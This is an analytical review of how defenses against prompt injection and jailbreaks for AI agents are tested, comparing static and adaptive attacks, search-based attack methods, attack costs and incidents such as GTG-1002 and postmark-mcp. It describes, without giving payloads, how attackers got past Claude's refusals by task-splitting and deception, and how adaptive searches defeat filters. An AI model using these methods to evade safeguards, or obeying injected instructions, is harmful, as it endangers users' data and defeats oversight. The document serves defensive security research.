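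GTG-1002 received the highest possible risk score in that analysis, but it used only 30 techniques from a standard catalog of attacker behavior, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It stood out because its software linked those techniques into whole operations. An attacker model that only lists techniques would therefore have understated the risk from this group.

By September 2026, Anthropic had seen every class of attacker it investigated, from state agencies to individuals, work in the same way. In one Russian espionage operation, agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware. If so, the agents rebuilt the malware until the products no longer recognized it.

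### Where a defense in the model would have helped

A model-level defense is meant to make the model itself refuse harmful requests or ignore planted instructions. The last column of the table gives the likely effect of such a defense in each case.

| Case | Access held | Knowledge of the model needed | Realized harm | Could the model have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp | The mail tool's code | None | Stolen email, amount unknown | No; the tool added the hidden copy |
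| FakeGit | Fake skills and tool servers in public catalogs | None | Number of infections unknown | Only when an agent chose or installed the tool |
| AGENTS.md in a downloads folder | A file the agent treats as instructions | None, but the attacker knew which file it reads | None; monitoring software blocked it | Yes, by refusing to install the package |
| CVE-2025-6514 | A server that the victim's connector contacts | None | None reported | No; the connector ran the command |
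| CVE-2025-59536 | Settings in a project that the victim opens | None, but the attacker had to know the harness | None reported | No; the harness ran the command |
| Stolen AI key | Use of the model in the owner's name | How to get useful work from it | A retail chain compromised | Partly, by refusing to help |
| GTG-1002 | Customer accounts and a custom harness | How to get past its refusals | A handful of intrusions | Partly; its refusals failed |

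None of these attackers needed the model's weights. In three of the seven cases, other software did the damage, so a model that never obeyed a malicious instruction would not have prevented it. A company could have prevented those attacks by checking its add-ons, limiting where they can send data and installing security updates.

Model-level defenses matter most against an attacking user, who may have removed every other safeguard by building their own harness. Claude's training didn't stop GTG-1002, because the operators lied about their purpose and each task looked harmless in isolation. Anthropic eventually noticed the sustained pattern across many requests. An attacker who ran an open-weight model on their own computers would avoid that monitoring and would have no account for a provider to close.

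Kodathala proposes moving authorization decisions out of the model and into aiAuthZ, a gateway on a separate computer that checks who made a request and whether that person may take the action. He tested 15 models using eight attacks based on an earlier study of live agents. Without the gateway, refusal rates ranged from 38 to 100 percent among the models that completed the evaluation. With it, none of the attacks succeeded against any of the 15 models.

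That result applies only when the attacker holds no component, credential or account. The gateway's design assumes that nobody has stolen the secret keys users sign their messages with. It isn't designed to stop an authorized owner from doing harm within their permissions. It also checks the tool call the model makes, so it would probably have approved an ordinary email and missed the copy that postmark-mcp sent afterward.

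## Defenses tested against attackers who do not adapt

Kodathala tested his gateway with eight attacks based on an earlier study. Researchers often test defenses this way, with static attacks, which are written before the defense exists. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack in response to the defense. A defense can stop every static attack in a test and still fail against someone who rewrites one of them.

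### Effort and access

Suppose the office assistant's vendor adds a filter that catches 99 of 100 known injection emails, and two strangers want the contracts. Both can email the company, and both could rent the same product to practice on. The first sends an old injection copied from a website, and the filter stops it. The second rents the product and rewrites the message each time the filter blocks it, until a version gets through. They have the same access but get opposite results, so an attacker model has to state the attacker's effort separately from access.

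*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "adaptive". Machine-learning papers often use the word for an attacker who knows how the defense works, which *PIPETTE* calls "defense-adaptive". Security researchers use it for an attacker who refines an attack by interacting with the target repeatedly, which *PIPETTE* calls "iterative-adaptive". Someone who has read the filter's documentation but can send only one email is defense-adaptive, while someone who rewrites a message fifty times without knowing what is blocking it is iterative-adaptive.

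Iteration requires feedback, so an outsider who wants to adapt usually has to rehearse on a rented copy first.

### Image classifiers in 2018

Researchers who attack image classifiers ran into the same problem years earlier. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers claimed that these defenses withstood attackers with full access to the model. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner defeated six completely and one partially, without giving the attacker more access or allowing larger changes to the image than the original papers had.

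The seven defenses all kept the attacker from getting a useful gradient, for example by adding a processing step whose slope can't be calculated, or by randomly altering each image. Standard attacks then failed, so the defenses appeared robust. Athalye and colleagues replaced the processing step with a smooth approximation, or averaged over the randomness, and the attacks worked again. The other two defenses used adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. One of these still classified 47 percent of the attacked images correctly.

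### Twelve defenses for language models

Seven years later, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reported similar results for language models. It tested 12 defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections, and its attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. Most of the papers that proposed these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero.

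The team defined three levels of access: white-box, black-box with the probabilities behind each output, and black-box with only the final text or label.

They also used four kinds of search. In each, the attacker repeatedly proposes texts, scores how well they work, and uses the best ones to propose more.

- *Gradient search* was the Greedy Coordinate Gradient method. The team tried it on only one defense and considers it unreliable for text.
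- *Reinforcement learning* trains an attacking model by rewarding it for texts that score well. For each test case, the team ran 32 sessions of five tries.
- *Evolutionary search* has a language model, here Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, rewrite promising earlier texts. It produced eight new versions at a time, with a limit of 800 queries.
- *Human search* took the form of a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people attempted 40 challenges. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but didn't know whether a defense was running.

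| Kind of defense | Defense | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Changing the prompt | RPO | 96% to 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filtering inputs or outputs | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | 90% or more |
| Filtering inputs or outputs | PIGuard | 71% |
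| Hiding a check from the attacker | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |
| Hiding a check from the attacker | Data Sentinel | Model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy |

The team used whichever attack it thought most likely to work on each defense, and the defenses were tested on different benchmarks, so the table is not a ranking of the defenses.

Static and adaptive tests of the same defense can give very different results, as they did for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. Spotlighting marks the text that the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside content. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces, the benchmark's own static attack succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time against these defenses, while an adaptive attack using evolutionary search succeeded more than 95 percent of the time.

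The results for individual models are less uniform. Each cell below gives the success rate of the static attack, then that of the evolutionary search.

| Model | No defense | Spotlighting | Prompt Sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30%, then 100% | 28%, then 99% | 21%, then 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35%, then 100% | 28%, then 99% | 25%, then 100% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5%, then 96% | 1%, then 99% | 4%, then 99% |
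| GPT-5 Mini | 0%, then 75% | 0%, then 47% | 0%, then 69% |

The 1 percent figure is for Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama that its developers had already trained to resist injections. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting hardly helped even against the static attack.

The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defense, so a static test could not have shown whether either defense helped. The adaptive attack succeeded 75 percent of the time with no defense and 47 percent with Spotlighting, which suggests that Spotlighting helped on this model. Nasr and colleagues nevertheless conclude that defenses of this kind add no robustness, and they expect that a bigger attack budget would break GPT-5 Mini too.

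The MELON results separate the two meanings of "adaptive", revising an attack repeatedly and knowing how the defense works. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls in both runs. On Llama 3.3 70B, an attacker who kept revising without knowing the design succeeded 76 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for one with full knowledge of it. Most of the attacker's success therefore came from repeated revision.

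As a group, people did better than the automated search. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search succeeded in 69 percent of them. But the search ran only once on each scenario, and up to several hundred people tried each one. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75 percent, and the other two did worse than the search.

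Most individual attempts failed. Against MELON, between 0.0 and 2.4 percent of contest submissions worked, depending on the model. A company could conclude that MELON was nearly secure if it looked only at the average success rate, or useless if it looked only at whether anybody had succeeded.

The 12 defenses also omit an important type, "plan-then-execute" designs, in which the agent decides which tools to call before it reads any outside content, so planted text can't add a new action. The team skipped these designs because its attacks would have been certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. The team notes that such designs suit only some tasks and make agents less useful. Five of its members had helped design CaMeL, one of the skipped defenses, so they had reason to know its strengths. The study is strong evidence against defenses that rely on a model or a filter to recognize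 an attack, but it did not test defenses that restrict what the agent can do.

### What it costs to break a defense

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with large computing resources, as cryptographers commonly do, because they wanted to learn whether each defense could be broken, not how hard that would be. By their standard, a defense that falls to a cluster of graphics processors running for 24 hours doesn't provide real security.

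A success rate of 95 percent leaves out much of what a company would want to know about its likely attackers, including how much the attack cost, how long it took, and how likely the victim was to notice the failed attempts. The figure also depends on the assumption that the attacker could see the result of each try.

The query counts give a partial answer. They show how many tries the evolutionary search typically needed before its first success in a scenario.

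| Model | No defense | Spotlighting | PIGuard | MELON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13 | 14 | 46 | 20 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 37 | 37 | 93 | 77 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 58 | 73.5 | 82 | 110 |

These medians exclude scenarios in which the search never succeeded, so they understate the effort an attacker needs. On MetaSecAlign, Spotlighting didn't increase the number of tries, while PIGuard multiplied it by two and a half. Two defenses may still differ a good deal in how well they deter an ordinary attacker, even if an unlimited attacker can break both.

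With PIGuard, though, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39 percent of ordinary tasks, down from 74 percent. The team doubts that such filters would still resist attacks if tuned to interfere less with normal work.

Needing even 93 tries would hardly deter an attacker who can rent a copy of the office assistant and practice on it, since that many tries might take just an afternoon.

Human effort is harder to price. The contest's prizes come to $500 per challenge, but this figure understates the labor involved because most participants won nothing. A criminal would have to pay for that labor or do it personally.

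Tests also rarely measure how patient an attacker is. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that build up over several sessions. No benchmark in the survey would cover an attacker who plants one harmless-looking note a week in the office assistant's memory. Chu classified the papers without a second person to check the labels, but a few wrong labels would be unlikely to hide a whole group of benchmarks.

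### Repeated attempts

If a single try works with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* independent tries works is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The table applies this formula to the lowest and highest attack success rates in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Number of tries | *p* = 0.5% | *p* = 8.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 8.5% |
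| 10 | 5% | 59% |
| 100 | 39% | Over 99.9% |

On a single try, an attack is 17 times as likely to work on the weaker model as on the stronger one, but over 100 tries it is only about two and a half times as likely. The stronger model's advantage is therefore much smaller against an attacker who persists.

Real tries are not independent, however, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's success. It underestimates an attacker who learns from failures. When Nasr and colleagues attacked Data Sentinel, their attacking model made no progress at first, then found a few texts that partly worked and rapidly improved them, so its later tries were far more likely to succeed than its first ones.

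But some targets resist nearly every attack, and more attempts against them achieve little. The evolutionary search mostly stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries. A defender can also react, for example by closing the attacker's account, so that later attempts cannot succeed.

Figures from Luo and Han's *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) show how large the error can be when the attacker doesn't learn. As a baseline for their jailbreak tests, they sent 100 plainly harmful requests to six models, repeating each request up to a fixed number of times. They counted a request as successful if the model complied at least once. The last column below shows the formula's predictions for the other numbers of tries, based on the result for five.

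| Tries per request | Requests that succeeded (average of six models) | Prediction if tries were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | |
| 15 | 30% | 54% |
| 36 | 34% | 84% |
| 80 | 37% | 98% |

The formula fails because requests differ in how likely the model is to answer them. The model usually answers some within a few tries and refuses others nearly every time, so sending every request 80 times mostly gets answers to the same ones again. For Claude Sonnet 4, the share rose only from 5 to 9 percent between 5 and 80 tries, while the formula predicts 56 percent.

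For the same reason, the figures of 39 percent and over 99.9 percent for the Arena's models are not forecasts. An average of 0.5 percent could mean that every scenario is slightly vulnerable or that a few are very vulnerable and the rest are safe. In the second case, someone who attacks a safe scenario may fail however often they try, while someone who finds a vulnerable one may need only a few messages.

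### Equal budgets

Because more tries produce more successes, a comparison between two attacks or two defenses means little unless both get the same number. In Luo and Han's results, a simple jailbreak called Prefix succeeded on 35.5 percent of requests within five tries, compared with 22.7 percent for plain requests that used no jailbreak. Within 80 tries, the plain requests reached 36.8 percent. Comparing that figure with Prefix's five-try result would wrongly suggest that the jailbreak made attacks less successful.

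A defense can also look stronger than it is if attackers get fewer tries against it. Suppose a developer tests an old filter with 100 tries per attack and a new one with 10. If each try has an independent 0.5 percent chance of getting past either filter, about 39 percent of attacks will get past the old filter and 5 percent will get past the new one, even though the filters are equally good.

Luo and Han limit the number of queries for each category of attack. An attack with several versions has to divide its queries among them, so it can't gain an advantage simply by having more versions. They also give attackers the same number of queries when testing defenses.

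Two attackers can make the same number of queries with different amounts of effort. Nasr and colleagues point out that people write slowly but often need fewer tries, while a program can make hundreds of tries unattended. A fair comparison between a person and a program should also include time and money, and a fair comparison between programs should include the computation they run without querying the target.

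### Large collections of similar attacks

Developers use adversarial training to prepare agents for attacks they haven't seen. They run an automated attack tool against the agent, collect the texts that work, and train the agent on them. Intuitively, a tool that finds more successful attacks should produce a safer agent.

He et al. tested this assumption in November 2026 by running two published tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 560 practice tasks. On Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 69 percent of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful texts. RL-Hammer broke 33 percent and collected 4,282.

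The researchers then trained each model on each collection in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the model practiced on its own and was rewarded for finishing the user's task without obeying the injection. In imitation training, it copied actions recorded when no attack was present. Finally, the researchers attacked the trained agents on 40 new tasks with three methods not used in training. The table shows the number of tasks on which the most successful method worked.

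| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 (27.5%) | 19 of 40 (47.5%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 (25%) | 11 of 40 (27.5%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 of 40 (15%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 of 40 (15%) | 5 of 40 (12.5%) |

In three of the four settings, the agent trained on the larger collection was easier to hijack than the one trained on the smaller collection, though not necessarily easier than an agent with no such training. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) explains that the team chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded against an unprotected Qwen3-4B on them.

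The evidence is weaker than "three of four" suggests, because three of the four gaps amount to only one or two tasks. For Llama-3.1-8B, the two collections were also nearly the same size, at 1,671 and 1,783 texts, so those two rows provide little evidence about the effect of size. The other two rows, for Qwen3-4B, point in opposite directions. The results show that a much larger collection doesn't guarantee a safer agent, but they don't establish that more attacks generally make an agent worse.

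The proposed explanation is plausible, however. Training rewards an attack tool for success, so once the tool finds a trick that works, it tends to use it everywhere. Both tools include measures to encourage variety, but these are based on wording. The RL-Hammer paper reported that its tool met the variety requirement by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on thousands of such texts may learn to resist little besides that one trick.

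To check this, He and colleagues had a language model describe the strategy behind each successful text and grouped similar descriptions. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how well the strategies in each collection accounted for a separate set of attacks. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score leveled off at about 0.2, and PISmith's stagnated or fell after the early stages. A third tool, which the researchers built to find new strategies, reached about 0.6. The scores depend on a language model's judgment and one set of comparison attacks, and the researchers were promoting their own tool. But the scores fit the observation that RL-Hammer's texts often differed only superficially.

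The same weakness affects tests of finished products. A vendor who reports that an agent withstood 10,000 attacks may have tested 10,000 strategies or one strategy in 10,000 wordings. The number of distinct strategies would be more informative, and so would results from an attacker free to invent new ones. He and colleagues ran both kinds of test on agents trained with their own method. Zorz reports that ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5 percent of the time on average, while attackers who rewrote their texts over about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10 percent of the 40 difficult tasks.

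### Whether AI makes adapting cheaper

Adapting an attack used to require a skilled person's time. In the evolutionary search, a commercial language model did the rewriting, and the median number of tries per success was between 13 and 110. The human teams in LLMail-Inject made an average of 89 to 506 failed submissions before they first beat a defense. The two studies used different defenses and models, so these figures don't show that AI needs fewer tries. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, people as a group needed fewer tries than the search. But AI clearly saves human labor, because the search can run overnight unattended.

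The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) on November 24. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated hacking tools with cheap open models, or with access bought from illegal resellers. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly used to compromise the European Commission in October.

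According to the NCSC, these tools work faster than unaided human attackers, search exhaustively, learn from failures immediately and cost little to run at scale. But the agency also said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

In the formula for repeated attempts, the NCSC describes a rise in *k*, the number of tries, more than a rise in *p*, the chance that each try succeeds. If tries are independent and each has a 0.5 percent chance of success, going from 10 tries to 100 raises the chance of at least one success from 5 to 39 percent. A test that assumes ten tries because people get tired or run out of money may therefore need updating even if attack techniques stay the same.

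The rise seems to have been quick. In September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Neither article gives a count of attacks or a price per attack, so the size of the change is unknown.

The NCSC's description also concerns attackers using AI against ordinary computer networks, so it isn't direct evidence that criminals are adapting prompt injections to the defenses of particular agents. Criminals could easily apply the same method to agents, since rewriting an email is at least as simple to automate as probing a network, but they would still need a reason to prefer it to stealing a password.

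Attackers may start using new techniques. On December 1, a week after its November statement, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, which contained no planted flaw. Models that can find a way into such a system on their own could raise *p* as well as *k*. This result is compatible with the November statement, because the test measured what the best models could do, while the statement described what attackers were doing that autumn.

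Persistence can expose attackers. The NCSC found the automated tools noisy and therefore easy to detect, though it warned that future tools might be stealthier. The noise helps a company only if its own systems receive the failed attempts, so it doesn't help when the attacker has rehearsed elsewhere.

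## Should an evaluation assume the strongest attacker?

Researchers disagree about how much knowledge, persistence and computing power a test should give the attacker. Some want every defense tested against the strongest attacker available, because a weaker one can miss a vulnerability. Others want tests to reflect what attackers would bother to do, because defenders don't have the resources to stop every attack.

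### The worst-case argument

Nasr and colleagues make the case for strong attackers in *The Attacker Moves Second*, the study that broke most of the 12 defenses it tested. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Designs leak, so a defense should not depend on the attacker's ignorance of it.
2. Attackers improve, so surviving today's attacks says little about next year's.
3. A defense that fails against a strong attacker gives the people who rely on it false confidence.
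4. Researchers should therefore test each defense against the strongest attacker they can.

The usual reason for applying Kerckhoffs's principle is that designs leak, as Claude Code's source code did. But the principle concerns knowledge of the design, so it doesn't imply that an attacker has the model's weights, knows what an employee will ask the agent, or can watch the agent's replies. Hofer and colleagues rely on the principle but treat access to the weights as a separate question. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) assumes the attacker knows every technical detail of the defense except secret credentials.

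Nasr and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs to justify assuming that the attacker also has large computing resources. Cryptographers can safely make that assumption because breaking a good cipher takes more computation than anyone has. No known filter for prompt injections is comparably hard to break, so an attacker with enough computing power will probably get past any of them.

Good evidence also supports the premise that attackers improve. Athalye and colleagues concluded in 2018 that a defense has to withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. In *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026), an automated research process found weaknesses in commercial agents without seeing the models' internals, private instructions or safety logic.

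However, better attackers don't threaten everyone equally. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley (2016) points out that two billion Internet users can't each face a determined attacker, because there are far too few attackers. Even if there were two million, users would outnumber them a thousand to one.

Nasr and colleagues observe that defenses with near-zero attack success on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks, so good benchmark results can give false confidence. The best objection is that the false confidence comes from what people claim about a defense, and a vendor who says only that a filter stops copied attacks misleads nobody. Nasr and colleagues themselves recommend filters as one part of a broader defense, because filters can stop unsophisticated attackers.

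Herley takes this objection further, arguing that if a defender must block every possible attack, blocking all but one is worth no more than blocking none, and there is no basis for choosing between partial measures. He concedes that hardly anyone believes this when it is stated outright. But he complains that people start from the strict rule, admit that it doesn't always apply, and never say when to abandon it.

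The conclusion also has a practical problem, because nobody can run the strongest possible attack. Failing to break a defense doesn't prove that it is unbreakable, as Nasr and colleagues acknowledge. In practice, "strongest" means the strongest attack that one team could devise and had the resources to run.

### The cost argument

Apruzzese and colleagues argue from economics that a real attacker chooses the cheapest way to reach a goal, and that a real defender has limited resources and deals with the most likely threats first. They conclude that a defense is worth having even if it stops only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. They want estimates of an attack's cost to include human labor as well as queries and computation.

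*Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020) also treats the cost of a successful attack as the best guide to whether the attack is realistic. That cost depends partly on how much of the attack a program can carry out.

Herley adds the cost of finding a victim worth attacking. Suppose that a share *d* of possible targets would yield a profit, and that a share *T* of attacks must pay off for the attacker to break even. The attacker looks for outward signs of a profitable target, such as a company's size or industry. When *d* is small, those signs must satisfy

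*t* / *f* ≥ *T* / *d*

where *t* is the share of profitable targets that show the signs and *f* is the share of unprofitable ones that do. If one company in 10,000 is worth attacking and one attack in 20 must pay off, the signs have to be 500 times as common among profitable targets. For comparison, Herley gives a ratio of about 14.5 for mammograms, which are the product of decades of research. Most companies that an attacker could rob profitably would therefore escape, because the attacker couldn't pick them out.

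This reasoning applies only to attackers who want money. A foreign intelligence service might spend far more to steal a company's contracts than anyone would pay for them. Herley also accepts the strict rule for systems that need very high assurance.

The claim that defenders have limited means is easier to accept, but it doesn't settle how much they should spend. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, calculate when a company should pay for a robust model, meaning one that attackers can't easily subvert. Such models are usually less accurate on ordinary inputs, and training one can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation. Let *A* be the ordinary model's accuracy, *p* the share of inputs that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy lost by making the model robust. If every mistake costs the same, the company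 breaks even when

*z* = *A* × *p*

If a model is 95 percent accurate and attacks make up 1 percent of inputs, a robust model is worthwhile only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, even before counting the cost of training. The researchers therefore advise most companies against building one.

But they also say that equal costs are unrealistic, since a fraudster who tricks a bank into a loan is less likely to repay it than an honest customer approved by mistake. If a mistake caused by an attacker costs *r* times as much as an ordinary one, their starting equation gives

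*z* = *rpA* / (1 − *p* + *rp*)

With *r* at 100 and the other figures unchanged, the company could accept a loss of about 48 points. The advice therefore depends heavily on *r* and *p*, which few companies know. Raff and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of the model's predictions, which would at least give an upper bound on *p*.

### Eight supposed real-world attacks

To judge how often such attacks happen, Raff and colleagues examined eight cases that others had presented as real-world or practical attacks on machine learning.

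| Case | What happened | Why it is weak evidence, or what would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance antivirus | Outsiders found text that made malware look harmless | They reported it to the company; no confirmed criminal use |
| Proofpoint spam filter | Outsiders built a copy of the filter and used it to evade the original | They did not attack the other parts of the system |
| Facial recognition service | A badly configured server exposed code and training data | Ordinary security would have prevented it |
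| Patterned hat | Academics evaded face recognition with a printed sticker | The sticker draws attention to the wearer |
| Speaker verification | Academics fooled a system that recognizes voices | The attack seemed to need a known room and distance |
| Translation service | Academics copied a model for one pair of languages | Copying the whole service would take thousands of repetitions |
| Chinese tax office | Criminals used stolen photos and deepfakes to obtain $77 million | Fingerprints or in-person registration would have helped |
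| Bing search | Google accused Microsoft of copying its results | Microsoft denied it; Google suffered little lasting harm |

The tax fraud is the only clear case of criminals causing serious harm. They needed stolen photographs and deepfakes but not the recognition model's weights, which supports the view that attackers prefer methods that take little effort.

However, the way Raff and colleagues selected attacks weakens their evidence about agents. They left out attacks that people carried out without automated help, such as when Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to write racist posts. The same rule would exclude many attacks on agents, because anyone who can write an email can attempt a prompt injection by hand.

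Judgments about realism also go out of date. Raff and colleagues doubted that anyone would steal a model by querying it, because building one seemed easier. Three years later, Anthropic accused three companies of doing this to Claude on a large scale.

Raff and colleagues still recommend robust models for governments, banks and companies whose models end up in other companies' products. They also expect that if a company improves only its ordinary security, attacks on its models will eventually become the easiest way in. Those who favor assuming the strongest attacker agree, and the two sides differ on this point mainly about when it will happen.

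### When attacks get cheaper

The main reply to the cost argument is that costs are falling. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that language models will let attackers tailor attacks to individual users. Herley, by contrast, expected attacks that require research on each victim to stay rare because their cost rises in proportion to the number of victims.

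By his formula, if automation made each attack 100 times cheaper, the attacker could break even with one success in 2,000 instead of one in 20. The required ratio would fall from 500 to 5, well below the figure for mammograms. The hundredfold saving is hypothetical, and Carlini and colleagues concede that some of their attacks are still too expensive to use widely. Herley's other obstacle, turning stolen access into money, may not become easier to overcome as quickly.

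In their study of Gmail's malware filter, Nasr and colleagues respond to the finding that real attackers don't compute gradients. They assume that an attacker without gradients would search in a similar way, by trying random changes and keeping the best. If so, a gradient attack is a fair substitute for repeated guessing. But the assumption doesn't cover attackers who bypass the model entirely.

The cost argument is stronger when outsiders can't practice attacks on the system. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* argues that most defenses against gradient attacks on network intrusion detectors cost a lot and achieve little, because real attackers have no access to the gradients and the detectors aren't built for outsiders to query. An office assistant that anyone can rent is much more exposed, because attackers can rent it too and practice on it.

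The two arguments suit different decisions. A company that relies on a single defense to protect its contracts needs to know whether a determined attacker can break that defense. When deciding whether to add a cheap filter to other protections, a company needs to know how many likely attacks the filter would stop.

### Too weak, too strong or in the wrong place

A test that assumes too weak an attacker produces false confidence. *AttriGuard* reports a test of MELON, the defense that runs the agent twice, on one set of 61 test cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent's model. MELON stopped every stock attack, but adaptive attacks succeeded in 82 percent of the same cases.

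Assuming too strong an attacker can lead a company to reject worthwhile defenses or to accept one that makes the agent much less useful. CaMeL, which plans the agent's actions before it reads outside content, stopped all the stock attacks in *AttriGuard*'s tests. But with CaMeL, the agent completed 38 percent of ordinary tasks, down from 58 percent, and took about 14 times as long.

Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose one task in 1,000 contains an injection, and 17 percent of injections succeed without a defense, the average for the stock attacks. Over 1,000 tasks, CaMeL would prevent about 0.17 successful attacks and cause about 196 extra failures. The company would benefit only if a successful attack did more harm than roughly 1,150 failed tasks. A leaked contract might well do that much harm, but an unwanted calendar entry would not.

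A test can also assume the wrong entry point. A company might spend its whole budget on filtering email and never check the add-on that sends it, which is where the postmark-mcp attacker got in. Giving the test's attacker more knowledge or more tries wouldn't fix this, because no number of malicious emails would reveal a tampered add-on.

Christodorescu and colleagues recommend placing fixed safeguards at several layers of a system and checking every request against a security policy. They also note that a security assessment covers only the components examined, so changing a trusted component calls for a new assessment.

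### One filter, three verdicts

Suppose the company protects its office assistant with PromptArmor, a filter that uses a language model to remove injected instructions from outside content. The figures below are *AttriGuard*'s results for PromptArmor with Gemini 2.5 Flash, applied here to the office assistant.

| Attacker | What the attacker does | Attack success with the filter | Verdict on the filter |
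|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger with a stock attack | Sends a known injection | 0.5%, down from 16.9% without it | Worth having |
| A stranger who adapts | Knows the filter and rewrites the email up to 200 times | 29.5% | Not enough by itself |
| The supplier of the mail add-on | Copies outgoing mail after the model has finished | Unaffected | Irrelevant |

The filter is worth using against the stock attacks. It prevents about 97 percent of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, and the agent still completes 54 percent of ordinary tasks, down from 58 percent.

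The company should not trust the filter to protect its contracts against the stranger who adapts. It could require an employee's approval before the assistant sends attachments outside the company. The filter may still be useful, but the test doesn't show how useful, because it didn't include an unprotected agent.

Against the add-on's supplier, the company needs controls on the add-on itself.

These verdicts are compatible, so a company that wants a single answer has to decide which of the three attackers it is worried about. Even the favorable verdict depends on the choice of filter. PIGuard, a trained classifier, did almost as well against the stock attacks, but the agent completed only 35 percent of ordinary tasks with it.

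### AttriGuard's two attackers

One compromise is to test a defense against two attackers and report both results, as *AttriGuard* does. The defense it proposes, also called AttriGuard, checks what prompted an agent's tool call. Whenever the agent proposes a call, AttriGuard runs the same model again with a less commanding version of the outside content. Another language model prepares this version by turning code-like structures into plain sentences and rewriting orders as descriptions of the text's content. At the strictest setting, it also weakens any reasons the text gives for acting. If the second run doesn't produce a similar call, AttriGuard blocks the original one.

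For example, suppose an employee asks the office assistant to summarize the mail, and a stranger's message contains an instruction to forward contracts. The call to forward them should be absent from the second run, but it should still be there if the employee asked for the forwarding.

The researchers call their two attackers "realistic" and "adaptive".

| | Realistic attacker | Adaptive attacker |
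|---|---|---|
| Knows the agent and its defense | No | Yes |
| Knows the user's task | No | Yes |
| Sees the agent's inputs and outputs | No | Yes |
| Test | Four stock attacks on 882 cases | Up to 200 tries on each of 61 cases |
| Success with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 6.6% (4 cases) |
| Success with Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 9.8% (6 cases) |

AttriGuard did much better against adaptive attacks than the other defenses in the same test, whose failure rates ranged from 25 to 82 percent. On Gemini, raising the limit to 500 tries produced no additional successful attacks.

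Reporting both figures is more informative than reporting either alone, but the main tests used AttriGuard's middle setting and the adaptive test used the strictest. In a separate comparison on GPT-4.1-mini, the agent completed 68 percent of ordinary tasks at the strictest setting and 71 percent at the middle one. A customer who combined the main results for usefulness with the adaptive results for security would be describing a configuration that the researchers didn't test.

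The adaptive figures are also imprecise, since four successes in 61 cases are compatible with a true rate of about 3 to 16 percent. Every successful attack had the goal of making the agent visit a particular website. An agent might reasonably do that to find more information, so the attacker didn't need to give it an order. A benchmark with more goals of this kind would probably have produced a higher rate.

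The adaptive attacker wasn't the strongest available either. The researchers attacked their own defense with an automated search adapted from *The Attacker Moves Second*. They didn't recruit human attackers, who as a group had outperformed the search in that study.

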